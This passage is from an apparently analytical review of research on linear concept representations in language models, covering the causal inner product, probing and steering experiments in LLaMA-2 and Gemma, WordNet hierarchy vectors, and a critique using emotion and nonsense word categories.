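The first two steps require no choice of inner product, because the dot product of a context embedding and an unembedding vector is a logit. The third step needs the token and context directions to match, which in Park and colleagues' terms means M = I. Jiang and colleagues argue that gradient descent pushes them towards alignment. Suppose training minimises L = exp(−uᵀv), where u is a token difference and v is the matching context difference. A step of size η adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v. The sum u + v grows by a factor of 1 + ηL, while the difference u − v shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηL, so u and v come to point the same way.

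Their theorem for a whole concept covers only one part of next-token prediction and assumes that the vectors start out perpendicular. In simulations of the full model with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between token and context directions was between 0.97 and 0.99.

The simulations also make orthogonality weaker evidence of independence, because models with enough dimensions learned nearly orthogonal directions even for concepts that depended on each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training makes each concept's vectors very long while the inner products between different concepts stay small, so the cosines fall towards zero. If LLaMA-2 behaves the same way, its Euclidean heatmap would be mostly blank whether or not the concepts were separable.

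The theory fits Gemma-2B less well, because that model was also trained with gradient descent but its Euclidean heatmap does not show the predicted orthogonality. The theory's simplified model does not share vectors between input and output. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that token and context directions may not match in real language models.

### Telling French from Spanish

The probing check tests whether a direction built from word pairs can classify text. Park and colleagues took 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia and cut each one off just before a word with a single-token translation, such as "musique" or "música". They computed the dot product of each context embedding with the French⇒Spanish direction. As they predicted, the product was negative for French contexts and positive for Spanish ones. The male⇒female direction did not distinguish the two languages.

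Whitening does not affect this result. The direction is an average of word differences, and the choice of inner product only determines the positive number by which Park and colleagues divide it. Using the Euclidean inner product would rescale the horizontal axis of their histograms but leave the classification unchanged.

The softmax also shows what the probe measures. Before scaling, its output for a context x is

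γ̃_Wᵀλ(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(yᵢ(1) | x) / P(yᵢ(0) | x)].

This is the average log-odds of 35 Spanish words against their French translations. The probe gives the right answer if LLaMA-2, partway through a Spanish article, tends to assign a higher probability to "año" than to "année", as any model reasonably good at both languages would.

The probe's success is therefore weak evidence for a common French⇒Spanish direction. If the 35 differences were all perpendicular to each other, the concept would have no common direction, but a Spanish context would still favour each Spanish word over its French translation. Every term in the average would then be positive, and the probe would work. The leave-one-out projections are much better evidence because they test whether one pair's difference resembles the others.

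The male⇒female result is more relevant to separability. It involves the dot product of a direction among words and a change among contexts, which stays the same however one rewrites the model's vectors. If the average score is the same in French and Spanish contexts, then moving from French to Spanish text does not shift the average log-odds of "actress" against "actor" and similar pairs, as separability requires. Because this test does not depend on a choice of matrix, the result is not evidence for Cov(γ)⁻¹ over any other matrix. A direction unrelated to either language might well give the same result.

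Park and colleagues claim that directions built from word pairs have an advantage over trained classifiers. If French text were disproportionately about men, a classifier trained on French and English contexts could detect sex as well as language, whereas a direction averaged from translations should not. The Wikipedia experiment does not compare the two approaches.

### Steering from "king" to "queen"

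For steering, Park and colleagues convert a word direction into a context direction, λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, and add α times this vector to λ(x), with α running from 0 to 0.4. They do this at the last layer, so the altered vector goes straight into the softmax. For any two tokens a and b, this changes the log-odds by

αλ̄_Wᵀ(γ(a) − γ(b)) = αγ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹(γ(a) − γ(b)) = α⟨γ̄_W, γ(a) − γ(b)⟩_C.

The change is α times the causal inner product of the concept direction with the difference between the two tokens. It does not depend on the context x, so one can calculate it from the unembedding vectors without running the model on any text. The same formula applies to the later steering results for hierarchies.

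The main experiment uses 15 prompts written by ChatGPT-4, including "Long live the", "Arthur was a legendary" and "He wore a crown, signifying he was the". Park and colleagues kept only prompts for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" as the most likely next word. They plotted each prompt as an arrow, with the log-odds of "queen" against "king" on the horizontal axis and the log-odds of "King" against "king" on the vertical axis. Steering along male⇒female moves the prompts sideways, steering along lower⇒upper moves them upwards, and steering along French⇒Spanish barely moves them. An appendix repeats the plot for the other 24 concepts.

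For a given concept, the formula requires all 15 arrows to be straight and to have the same length and direction. They differ only in where they start, so the prompts are not 15 separate confirmations. Each plot contains only two new numbers, the inner products of the concept direction with γ(queen) − γ(king) and with γ(King) − γ(king).

The second number is closely related to a cell of the heatmap. The inner product of male⇒female and lower⇒upper equals the inner product of male⇒female with each lower⇒upper pair's difference, averaged over all the pairs and divided by the length of γ̃ for lower⇒upper. The vertical movement for "king" and "King" is one term of this kind, so a small movement is unsurprising if the heatmap cell is near zero.

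A random direction would also produce roughly the same French⇒Spanish plot. In the whitened space, the difference between two random tokens has a standard deviation of 1.4 along any direction, so at α = 0.4 a random direction typically changes the log-odds by about 0.6. This looks like no movement on axes that span 15 to 20 units.

The sideways movement for male⇒female is large, but including the test pair in the word list may be enough to guarantee it. Park and colleagues use "king" and "queen" as a standard example of the concept, so the pair is probably among the 11 that make up the direction, and they do not describe leaving it out for this experiment. Even if the 11 pairs had nothing in common, each would have a projection of about 90/√11, or 27, onto the direction of their average. Steering at α = 0.4 would then raise the log-odds by about 11, multiplying the odds of "queen" against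 "king" by more than 50,000. If the pairs shared a common component of length 15, as in the earlier estimates, and the direction left out "king" and "queen", the log-odds would rise by about 2.8, multiplying the odds by about 16. Steering with a direction that excluded the test pair would be easy and much more informative.

Higher odds for "queen" also do not show that steering changed the sex, since "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and card rank too. The most likely tokens across the whole vocabulary are more informative, so the table shows the top four for three prompts, before and after steering along male⇒female.

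| Prompt | Before steering | At α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king, King, Queen, queen | queen, Queen, lady, woman |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king, em, leader, r | queen, woman, lady, wife |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king, monarch, member, her | woman, queen, female, her |

"Em" and "r" are pieces of words such as "emperor" and "ruler". The rise of "lady" and "wife" is hard to explain by playing cards or first letters. Steering adds a fixed amount to each token's logit regardless of context, so the top words depend on both these amounts and the prompt's original ranking. If "lady" and "wife" are not in the 11 pairs, the increases in their logits are evidence that the direction generalises beyond the words that define it, but readers cannot check this because the paper does not print the full list of pairs.

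Park and colleagues also count "her" among the words that reflect the concept in the third prompt. But "her" was already in fourth place before steering, probably as the beginning of "hereditary", since "usually a her" is not normal English. Steering at α = 0.2 moves the token to first place because it is a feminine pronoun, even though the model was probably using it for something else.

The log-odds between two words don't show how steering changes the probability of either word, or of any other word. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues themselves write that "logit differences are not probabilities". Suppose "king" has a probability of 0.7, and "queen", "King" and an unrelated word have 0.1 each. Steering adds 2 to the logit of "queen", 5 to that of the unrelated word, and nothing to those of "king" and "King". The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise and those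 of "King" against "king" stay the same, as the theory predicts. But the probability of the unrelated word rises to 0.91, and that of "queen" falls to 0.05.

The 2026 paper therefore measures the whole output distribution. It uses Gemma-3-4B, contexts from web text and more than 300 word pairs to track the total probability of a concept's word pairs, how far the distribution over everything else shifts, and how much the ranking changes. Its proposed method, dual steering, recomputes the covariance at every small step, weighting each token by its current probability. On all three measures, dual steering disturbs the rest of the output less than adding the direction of a linear probe, which can push probability onto unrelated words such as "to". The experiments do not include steering with the fixed matrix Cov(γ)⁻¹, so they do not show how the 2024 method would score.

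### Correlations across the vocabulary

The last check tests the assumption behind Cov(γ)⁻¹. Park and colleagues scored every token on male⇒female and English⇒French. A token's score is λ̄_Wᵀγ, and steering adds α times that score to the token's logit. The covariance of the two sets of scores reduces to γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z, which is the heatmap entry for the two concepts, with its sign. The variance of each set is γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, which equals one because Park and colleagues scale every direction to length one. The correlation coefficient therefore equals the heatmap entry too. The plots cover the entire vocabulary, so the two don't differ even by sampling error.

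The correlation they found between verb⇒3pSg and verb⇒Ving is likewise the bright cell in the heatmap's verb block, so both plots were bound to match the heatmap.

A scatter plot can still show dependence that a correlation coefficient misses. Park and colleagues' stated assumption is that the scores are independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated, although their proof requires only the weaker condition. If French tokens had both unusually high and unusually low male⇒female scores, the correlation could be zero without the scores being independent. Park and colleagues use the plots only to check for correlation.

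### Testing the matrix against measured contexts

Of the four checks, only the comparison with the Euclidean inner product tests Cov(γ)⁻¹ against a serious alternative. The correlation plots repeat heatmap entries, and the steering plots apply the same inner product to individual word pairs. Probing uses new information, the model's response to real text, but its result is the same whichever matrix defines the inner product.

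One could test the matrix M directly by measuring a context direction instead of computing it from words. In the theory, multiplying a word direction by M gives the context direction for the same concept. The test would average the differences between the context embeddings of sentences and their translations, then check whether Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ or plain γ̄ better predicts which tokens' logits the average difference raises or lowers.

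Jiang and colleagues have already done half of this. For each of four language pairs, they took 150 random translated sentence pairs, filtered them by length, and compared the average difference between the paired sentences' LLaMA-2 context embeddings with the 27 word directions. The French–Spanish context difference aligned best with related word concepts, though the cosines were well below those in the simulations. They used ordinary cosine similarity throughout, so the experiment does not show whether multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ would have improved the alignment.

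*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* also builds directions from pairs of contexts, and is tested with both the Euclidean inner product and whitening. But in its method the choice affects only each pair's weight in the average, so if the pairs point in similar directions, the two averages will be nearly the same whichever inner product is right.

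## The WordNet hierarchy in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B

Word pairs cannot define every concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. In their second paper, Park and colleagues therefore replaced word pairs with sets of words, such as all the words for animals. They tested the method on Gemma-2B and then Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. This let them test more than 900 concepts, up from 27 in the first paper. The theory also predicts right angles within families of related concepts, such as animal, mammal and bird.

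### Concepts inside other concepts

Each attribute w has a set Y(w) of tokens that have it. Y(mammal), for example, contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". An attribute z is subordinate to w, written z ≺ w, if Y(z) ⊆ Y(w). Mammal is subordinate to animal because every mammal word is also an animal word. Any attribute whose set is contained in another's would count as subordinate to it, whatever the words mean.

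A contrast between two attributes can also be subordinate to a feature. Dog⇒cat is subordinate to the feature "is a mammal" because dogs and cats are both mammals. Dog⇒eagle is not subordinate to mammal⇒bird, since changing a dog into an eagle also changes a mammal into a bird.

Park and colleagues then strengthen their definition of a linear representation. Adding the direction for animal to a context must raise the probability of an animal word, and it must not affect any causally separable or subordinate concept. For example, it must not change the odds of a mammal word relative to a bird word. If it did, the direction would represent a mixture of animal and mammal.

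### Why all animal words must project equally

Theorem 4 follows from applying this requirement to single words. Let ℓ be a direction of length one that represents animal, and let g(y) be the whitened vector of token y. Adding ℓ to a context changes the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by ℓᵀ(g(cat) − g(dog)). Both words are animals, so the contrast between them is subordinate to animal and this change must be zero. "Cat" and "dog" therefore have the same dot product with ℓ. The same argument applies to "table" and "Paris", which are both non-animals. With a suitable choice of origin, the dot product for non-animals is zero, and the theorem reads

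ℓᵀg(y) = b if y ∈ Y(animal), and ℓᵀg(y) = 0 otherwise, with b > 0.

Park and colleagues define the vector representation ℓ_w of an attribute w as its direction scaled to length b_w. The normalised projection of a word y, ℓ_wᵀg(y) / ‖ℓ_w‖², then equals 1 for every word with the attribute, which they give as the theoretical prediction in their conference slides.

No real model is likely to satisfy the theorem exactly. For Gemma-2B, that would require solving about 256,000 equations, one for each token, with only 2,048 coordinates. Park and colleagues also expect training to find only approximate representations, with projections scattered around b and zero and a spread that is small compared with b.

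### Four predicted right angles

Because the vectors have lengths, it makes sense to subtract one from another. Theorem 8 makes four claims about the results.

| Part | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | ℓ_w ⊥ ℓ_z − ℓ_w, if z ≺ w | animal ⊥ mammal − animal |
| (b) | ℓ_w ⊥ ℓ_z₁ − ℓ_z₀, if z₀ and z₁ are both subordinate to w | animal ⊥ bird − mammal |
| (c) | ℓ_w₁ − ℓ_w₀ ⊥ ℓ_z₁ − ℓ_z₀, if the contrast z₀⇒z₁ is subordinate to w₀⇒w₁ | animal − plant ⊥ bird − mammal |
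| (d) | ℓ_w₁ − ℓ_w₀ ⊥ ℓ_w₂ − ℓ_w₁, if w₂ ≺ w₁ ≺ w₀ | mammal − animal ⊥ dog − mammal |

Part (a) follows from Theorem 4. The vector ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal has the same dot product with every mammal word, a different one with every other animal word, and zero with all other words, so it represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. This contrast is subordinate to animal, so adding ℓ_animal to a context must not affect it. Therefore ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal and ℓ_animal must be perpendicular under the causal inner product.

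Part (a) has a shorter derivation if the mammal vector is the average of the mammal words' vectors, which is roughly true of the estimates in the experiment. Every mammal word is an animal word, so its dot product with ℓ_animal is ‖ℓ_animal‖². The average has the same dot product, so ℓ_animalᵀ(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0. On this reading, part (a) means that mammal words project on the animal vector just as strongly as animal words in general.

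Parts (b), (c) and (d) follow from part (a), so they are not separate predictions. Subtracting part (a) for mammal from part (a) for bird gives part (b), and applying part (a) to the three pairs in the chain dog, mammal, animal gives part (d). Part (c) also needs the fact that plant is perpendicular to bird − mammal, which holds because neither birds nor mammals are plants.

The theorem also assumes that the vectors exist and that the inner product is causal. It proves where the vectors must point under those assumptions, but not that Gemma has such vectors or that whitening gives the right inner product. A cosine far from zero could mean that either assumption is false. A cosine near zero supports the theory only if there is separate evidence that the vectors exist, since unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular too. Park and colleagues therefore tested whether the vectors exist before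 measuring the angles.

### The word lists

WordNet groups words into synsets, or sets of synonyms, and links each synset to more general ones. For example, mammal.n.01 is the synset for the first meaning of "mammal" as a noun. Park and colleagues treated each synset as an attribute and assigned it all the words in the synsets below it. They added plurals, verb tenses, and capitalized and uncapitalized versions. They used only tokens that begin with a space, which excludes fragments from the middle of words, and kept the synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets.

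The lists are much longer than those in the first experiment, which had 4 to 63 pairs, but they overlap heavily. "Dog" is in the lists for mammal, animal and everything above them, so the 593 results for nouns are not independent. The lists also mix word senses, which probably adds some noise. For example, "crane" is in the bird list, but its single vector also represents the machine.

### Estimating a vector from a word list

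The estimator is a four-step variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding a direction that separates two groups while keeping each group compact.

1. Whiten the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary.
2. Average the whitened vectors of the synset's words to get m_w. Since the vocabulary is centred at zero, m_w is also the difference between the synset's average and the vocabulary's.
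3. Estimate the covariance matrix S_w of the synset's words, multiply m_w by its inverse, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction u_w = S_w⁻¹m_w / ‖S_w⁻¹m_w‖.
4. Set the length to the average projection of the synset's words on that direction, so that ℓ_w = (u_wᵀm_w)u_w.

In the third step, the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the synset's words differ. Some animal words are singular and others plural, for example, so a direction that separates "dog" from "dogs" should contribute little to the animal vector.

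S_w is hard to estimate because it has 2,098,176 distinct entries, while 50 words in 2,048 dimensions provide only 102,400 numbers. The deviations of 50 words from their average span at most 49 dimensions. In the other 1,999, the measured variance is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. A pseudo-inverse, which ignores the zero-variance directions, makes things worse. If the 50 vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their average is perpendicular to all their deviations, so the pseudo-inverse maps the average to zero.

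Park and colleagues solve this with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which replaces the measured covariance S with a compromise:

(1 − δ)S + δμI.

Here μ is the average variance per dimension, and the method computes δ, a number between 0 and 1, from the data. Any δ above zero gives every direction some variance, which makes the matrix invertible. At δ = 1 the estimate points along the plain average m_w, while a smaller δ makes more use of the differences between words. Park and colleagues also tried estimating with the plain average and found that the words' projections on it varied more.

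### Held-out words

To test whether the vectors exist, Park and colleagues fitted each one to 70 per cent of a synset's words and projected the remaining 30 per cent onto it. They plotted the mean and standard deviation of the normalised projections for the training words, the held-out words and random words from the vocabulary.

The method largely fixes two of these averages. Training words average exactly 1 because the fourth step sets the length to make them do so, and random words average about 0 because whitening centres the vocabulary. The real test is therefore the held-out words, which Park and colleagues report average close to 1 for most noun synsets. The verb hierarchy shows the same pattern. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out average fell to about 0. They plot the results but do not report how many synsets the method failed for.

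The held-out average near 1 is too large to be explained by chance. A typical whitened token in Gemma-2B has length √2,048, or about 45, so the average of 35 unrelated tokens has length 7.6. The normalised projection of another unrelated token then has a standard deviation of 0.13, and the average of 15 such projections has a standard error of 0.034. An average near 1 is therefore about 30 standard errors from zero.

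However, shuffling removes every resemblance between words, including those unrelated to the category. The lists contain spelling variants such as "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs", and Park and colleagues do not say that they kept these together when they split the lists. A held-out "Dogs" may therefore project strongly on the animal vector simply because "dogs" was a training word. All the words in a noun list are also English nouns, unlike most of the 256,000 tokens from which the random words come.

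A rough calculation shows how much these resemblances could contribute. Suppose each word's vector is the sum of a component of length s shared by the whole list and a remainder unrelated to the other words. If the estimator is the plain average over n training words, the expected held-out projection is s² / (s² + 2,048/n). The table gives the values for different kinds of resemblance.

| What the words have in common | 35 training words | 700 training words |
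|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Only spelling variants resemble each other | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| All are English nouns | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| A category component of length 15 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The calculation for the spelling variants assumes that every word has four forms, that any two of them have a cosine of 0.5, and that different words are unrelated. On average, the training set then contains about 2.1 of a held-out form's three other variants. Even if the four forms had identical vectors, the held-out average would be only about 0.7. The calculation for the English nouns assumes that they make up a tenth of the vocabulary. Whitening sets the variance along every direction to one, so the shared component of such a large group can have a length of at most 3.

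Values near 1 for short lists therefore require something shared by different words in the category. For long lists near the top of the hierarchy, much of the result could come from the words all being English nouns. Comparing held-out mammals with birds would be a harder test than comparing them with random tokens. Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would remove the effect of spelling variants.

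The held-out test is good evidence that the words in most categories share a direction that distinguishes them from other words, but it provides little evidence about the angles in Theorem 8. Suppose mammals make up half of the animal words and have an average normalised projection of 1.3, while other animals average 0.7. The held-out average for animal would be 1, as predicted, but if each vector were the average of its category's words, ℓ_animalᵀ(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) would be 0.3‖ℓ_animal‖² instead of zero. Park and colleagues measured these angles separately.

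### Similarity between related categories

Park and colleagues also compared the vectors of different synsets. For every pair of noun synsets, they counted the links on the shortest path between them in WordNet and converted the distance to a closeness score, 1 / (1 + number of links). A parent and child have a score of 1/2, and two siblings, such as bird and mammal, have a score of 1/3. A heatmap of these scores looks much like a heatmap of the cosines between the vectors. Park and colleagues call the match clear but do not report a correlation.

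After shuffling, parents and children still have similar vectors, while siblings are nearly perpendicular. Parents and children stay similar because the child's words are also in the parent's list. If all the word vectors are perpendicular to each other and equally long, and the child has n of the parent's N words, the cosine between their averages is √(n/N). A child with half of its parent's words has a cosine of 0.71 with it, and a child with a tenth has 0.32, whatever the words mean. The similarity between siblings is therefore better evidence of meaning than the similarity between parents and children.

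Park and colleagues regard the sibling result as a prediction of their theory, but the theory does not imply it. They reason that bird and mammal each equal the animal vector plus a perpendicular part, so they share a component and should have a substantial cosine. For a counterexample, let mammal be (1, 0), bird (0, 1) and animal (½, ½). Animal is perpendicular to both mammal − animal, which is (½, −½), and bird − animal, which is (−½, ½). All the conditions of part (a) hold, yet mammal and bird are perpendicular, because the shared component contributes ½ to their dot product and the remaining parts contribute −½.

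The exact theory predicts no extra similarity between siblings such as bird and mammal. According to Theorem 4, every word that isn't a mammal has a dot product of zero with the mammal vector, whether it is "robin" or "truck". If the bird vector is close to an average of bird words, it should be no more similar to the mammal vector than the truck vector is. The observed similarity between siblings means that pushing Gemma towards mammals also makes birds more likely relative to trucks. This is sensible behaviour for a language model and good evidence that the vectors reflect meaning, but it departs from the exact representations that the theorems assume.

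### Steering the parent and watching the child

If the theory is right, adding a parent contrast such as plant⇒animal to a context should shift the odds between plants and animals without shifting those between mammals and reptiles. Park and colleagues tested three such pairs, using parent contrasts scaled to length one. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds over all pairs of words from the two categories.

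| Parent contrast added | Change in the parent contrast | Child contrast | Change in the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The change is the same in every context, as it is when steering "king" to "queen". The average change in a child contrast is close to the inner product in part (c), so the table tests part (c) for three families.

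The child averages are close to zero, but the log-odds for individual word pairs do change. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that adding plant⇒animal typically multiplies or divides the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by about 3.4. A random direction would have a similar effect, typically changing the log-odds between two random tokens by about 1.4. It would also leave the average nearly unchanged, since it would typically change the mean log-odds by only 0.22 if the averages for mammals and reptiles were 10 units apart.

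The changes in the parent contrasts are large partly because Park and colleagues measured the effect on the same full word lists they used to fit the vectors. Two lists of 50 unrelated words each would give a change of √(2 × 2,048/50), or about 9.0. If each word had four spelling variants with pairwise cosines of 0.5, the change would rise to 14.3, almost the value for scientist⇒contestant. Two lists of 500 unrelated words each would give only about 2.9. Given the held-out results, real category structure surely contributes to the measured changes, but the table cannot show how much.

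### LLaMA-3-8B

Park and colleagues repeated the analysis of nouns with LLaMA-3-8B and describe the findings as largely analogous. Most synsets have vector representations according to the held-out test, the cosines resemble the WordNet distances, and parts (a) and (d) of Theorem 8 hold approximately. They present these results only in plots.

The replication makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to Gemma. LLaMA-3-8B, unlike Gemma-2B, has separate vectors for input and output, so the result does not require shared vectors. But both experiments use the same dictionary and estimator, so any part of the pattern that comes from nested lists, spelling variants or whitening would appear in LLaMA-3 as well.

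### Later papers on hierarchies

Two papers from 2026 build on this work without repeating the angle test. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the intermediate layers of four Llama and Qwen models. They used multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth", which Park and colleagues' method cannot handle. For each level of a hierarchy, they learned a linear map from the representation of a child, such as Osaka, to that of its parent, Japan. They then used the map to build a vector for each parent and checked whether that vector identified the right children.

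In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the correct parent for 72 per cent of organisms and 93 per cent of organisations, averaged across levels. Swapping one parent's vector for another's changed the model's preferred answer in 57 per cent of cases in both domains. Sakata and colleagues split training and test data by whole branches, which was stricter than Park and colleagues' split. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa, so spelling variants of the training words could not help.

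Sakata and colleagues cite the orthogonality of hierarchical concepts as an earlier finding. They find that subspaces overlap less between domains than within them, but this comparison involves locations and persons, not a parent concept and its child. Their results support the claim that models encode hierarchies linearly, and don't depend on whether hierarchical concepts are orthogonal.

In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) represents a concept by its attributes instead of its members. A bird, for example, is something that has feathers and lays eggs. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and one concept falls under another if it has the other's attributes. The concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a closest common generalisation and a closest common specialisation.

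Xiong estimated the attribute directions with a shrinkage discriminant similar to Park and colleagues', but applied it to the models' last hidden states. On WordNet animals, the directions recovered GPT-4o's attribute labels with an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 83.2 per cent in Gemma-7B. A baseline using simple averages scored 50.1 per cent, which supports using the discriminant. The F1 score for predicting which animal concepts fall under which others was 75.1 per cent. Xiong cites the right angles between causally separable concepts and within hierarchies as background but measures neither. The lattice doesn't depend on them, since its simplest form requires only that the attribute directions be linearly independent, a much weaker condition than being perpendicular.

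## Emotion words and nonsense categories in Gemma-2B

Park and colleagues illustrated hierarchical orthogonality, the claim that the animal vector is at right angles to mammal − animal, with two-dimensional plots of animal words in Gemma-2B. Golechha and colleagues ran the same code on emotion words and on categories of unrelated words, and got plots much like the ones for animals. They published the result in 2024 as *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and expanded it for the ICLR 2025 blog track. They were responding to the first version of Park and colleagues' paper, from June 2024, which had fewer controls than the current one.

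### The word lists and the plots

For the animal plots, Park and colleagues wanted more familiar categories than WordNet groups such as "chordate" and "aquatic vertebrate". Instead of using WordNet, they had ChatGPT-4 write lists of animals and plants, which they inspected by hand. They divided the animals into mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects.

Golechha and colleagues also got their lists from ChatGPT. The emotion set has six categories: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Joy includes "mirth" and "bliss", and sadness includes "anguish" and "melancholy". The categories overlap a little, since "displeasure" and "disdain" appear under both anger and disgust. The nonsense set has five categories of about a hundred words each. "Random 1" begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", and "random 2" with "sandwich", "yo-yo" and "plank".

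Each plot projects the whitened word vectors from 2,048 dimensions onto the plane that contains two chosen vectors. Grey points mark the whole vocabulary, and coloured points mark the words in the lists. Park and colleagues used three planes for the animals:

- animal and mammal, for part (a) of Theorem 8
- animal and bird − mammal, for part (b)
- animal − plant and bird − mammal, for part (c)

In the first plot, the mammal words lie in the upper right, while other words are spread around zero on the vertical axis.

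The emotion words gave a similar picture, which Golechha and colleagues found reasonable enough. They then plotted the joy words in the plane of emotion and sadness. Because joy and sadness are opposites, they expected the joy words to cluster at a negative value on the sadness axis, but the words were spread around zero. The nonsense words produced the same pattern when plotted in the plane of "random 1" and all the nonsense words together. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the right angles occur almost everywhere, including where they should not. The expanded version adds plots made with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

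### What a two-dimensional plot can show

A reader who commented on the expanded critique asked why anyone would expect the nonsense plot to look different. The mammal words are also animal words, so they contribute to the estimates of both the mammal and animal vectors. Likewise, the words in "random 1" contribute to the estimates of both "random 1" and the nonsense parent. A word usually projects positively on an average that includes it, so the words of the smaller category tend to appear in the upper right of the plot whatever they mean.

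The same reader looked at the plotting code and found that the vertical axis is apparently not the mammal vector itself. The code subtracts the part of the mammal vector that lies along the animal vector and uses what is left:

vertical axis = ℓ_mammal − (uᵀℓ_mammal)u, where u is the animal direction scaled to length one.

This is the standard way to build perpendicular axes from two vectors that are not perpendicular. The code therefore produces the right angle between the axes, and it would do so for any two vectors that do not lie on the same line.

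Readers can still test part (a) on the plot by looking at the tip of the mammal arrow instead of the axes. Suppose the animal vector has length 10 and ends at (10, 0). If mammal − animal is perpendicular to animal, the mammal vector must end directly above that point, say at (10, 12). If it ended at (13, 12), the difference would be (3, 12), and its cosine with the animal vector would be 0.24. That is about eleven times the random-direction yardstick of 0.022, but it would appear on a crowded plot as a tilt of only 14 degrees from vertical, so a printed cosine would be a much better test.

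The mammal vector itself is not perpendicular to the animal vector, and the theory does not predict that it should be. In the nonsense plot, "random 1" and its parent are not independent random vectors, so high dimension alone cannot explain the result. "Random 1" has a fifth of its parent's words, and as with the shuffled WordNet lists, the shared words alone would give the two vectors a cosine of about 0.45. High dimension matters only because it makes the individual word vectors nearly perpendicular.

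We can estimate roughly where the points should fall by assuming that there are five categories of 100 words, that each category's vector is a plain average, and that each whitened word has length 45, the typical value in Gemma-2B. The table compares unrelated words with words that have shared meanings. In the second case, all words in the parent category share a component of length 10, and the words in each of the five smaller categories share a further component of length 10, perpendicular to all the others.

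| Words | Unrelated words (horizontal, vertical) | Words with shared meanings (horizontal, vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen category | (2.0, 4.0) | (11.1, 9.8) |
| The other four categories | (2.0, −1.0) | (11.1, −2.5) |
| The rest of the vocabulary | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

These are average positions, and individual tokens scatter around them by about one unit in each direction because whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of one along every axis.

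In both columns, the chosen category is in the upper right, the other categories are on the right and slightly below zero, and everything else is around the origin. The nonsense plot therefore had to resemble the animal plot in layout. Golechha and colleagues are right that this layout is not evidence of a semantic hierarchy. But the two cases differ in how far the words lie from the origin compared with the scatter. Along the horizontal axis, the meaningful parent's words are eleven units from the rest of the vocabulary, while the nonsense parent's words are only two units away.

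The plots also colour all the words in each list, including the ones used to estimate the vectors. Leaving some words out of the estimates and plotting only those would help distinguish real categories from nonsense ones. Left-out nonsense words would fall back to the origin if they were unrelated to the others, while left-out mammals would stay close to the other mammals. The WordNet experiment uses a 70/30 split to do this for the averages, but not for the plots.

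### The angle between joy and sadness

Kiho Park, the first author of the hierarchy paper, replied to the critics in a comment. According to the caption of the joy plot, sadness was perpendicular to sadness − joy. Park pointed out that the code had estimated vectors only for sadness and for all emotions, never for joy. When he estimated both from the critics' own word lists, he found

cos(sadness, joy) = 0.2246 and cos(sadness, sadness − joy) = 0.6818.

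The first value is about ten times the random-direction yardstick, so joy and sadness are clearly not orthogonal in Gemma-2B. They are not opposites either, because the cosine is positive. Overlapping word lists probably don't explain this result, because two equally long lists of otherwise unrelated words would have to share 22 per cent of their words to produce this cosine, and few words for joy are also words for sadness.

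The second value is less informative than it seems. If vectors a and b are perpendicular and equal in length, the cosine between a and a − b is 0.71, so 0.68 is ordinary for vectors that are not closely related. The two cosines imply that the joy vector is about 88 per cent as long as the sadness vector. The second cosine does show that the caption was wrong. A right angle there would mean something nobody had proposed, that joy is related to sadness as mammal is to animal.

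Park also wrote that the plot contained no information about the joy vector, which is slightly too strong. If the vector is close to the average of the joy words, the centre of their cluster shows where the vector falls in the plane. But the plane leaves out 2,046 of the 2,048 dimensions, including most of what distinguishes joy from other emotions, so the plot does not show the angle between joy and sadness.

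The plot and the cosine are compatible because the vertical axis is the sadness vector with its component along the emotion vector removed. What remains is roughly what distinguishes sadness from emotions in general. A joy word at zero on this axis can still project positively on the full sadness vector. For example, if the joy and sadness vectors both have length 10 and each extends 4.7 units along the emotion direction, that part alone gives them a cosine of 0.22.

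Removing the emotion component also changes the expected position of the joy words. If the emotion direction is close to the average of all the emotion words, their vertical positions must average about zero. With six categories of equal size and the sadness words at 10, the other five categories must average about −2. The joy words would therefore have to lie well below −2 to show a special opposition to sadness. A spread around zero suggests that Gemma does not place joy further from sadness than it places anger or fear. This result is informative about joy words but is weak evidence on whether the theory of hierarchies is right.

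A positive cosine is not surprising for a model that predicts words. "Joy" and "sadness" are both abstract nouns and fit many of the same sentences, such as one that begins "She was overcome with". So a context that makes one likely often makes the other more likely too, at least compared with "truck". People call the words opposites because they differ in one respect, despite their many similarities.

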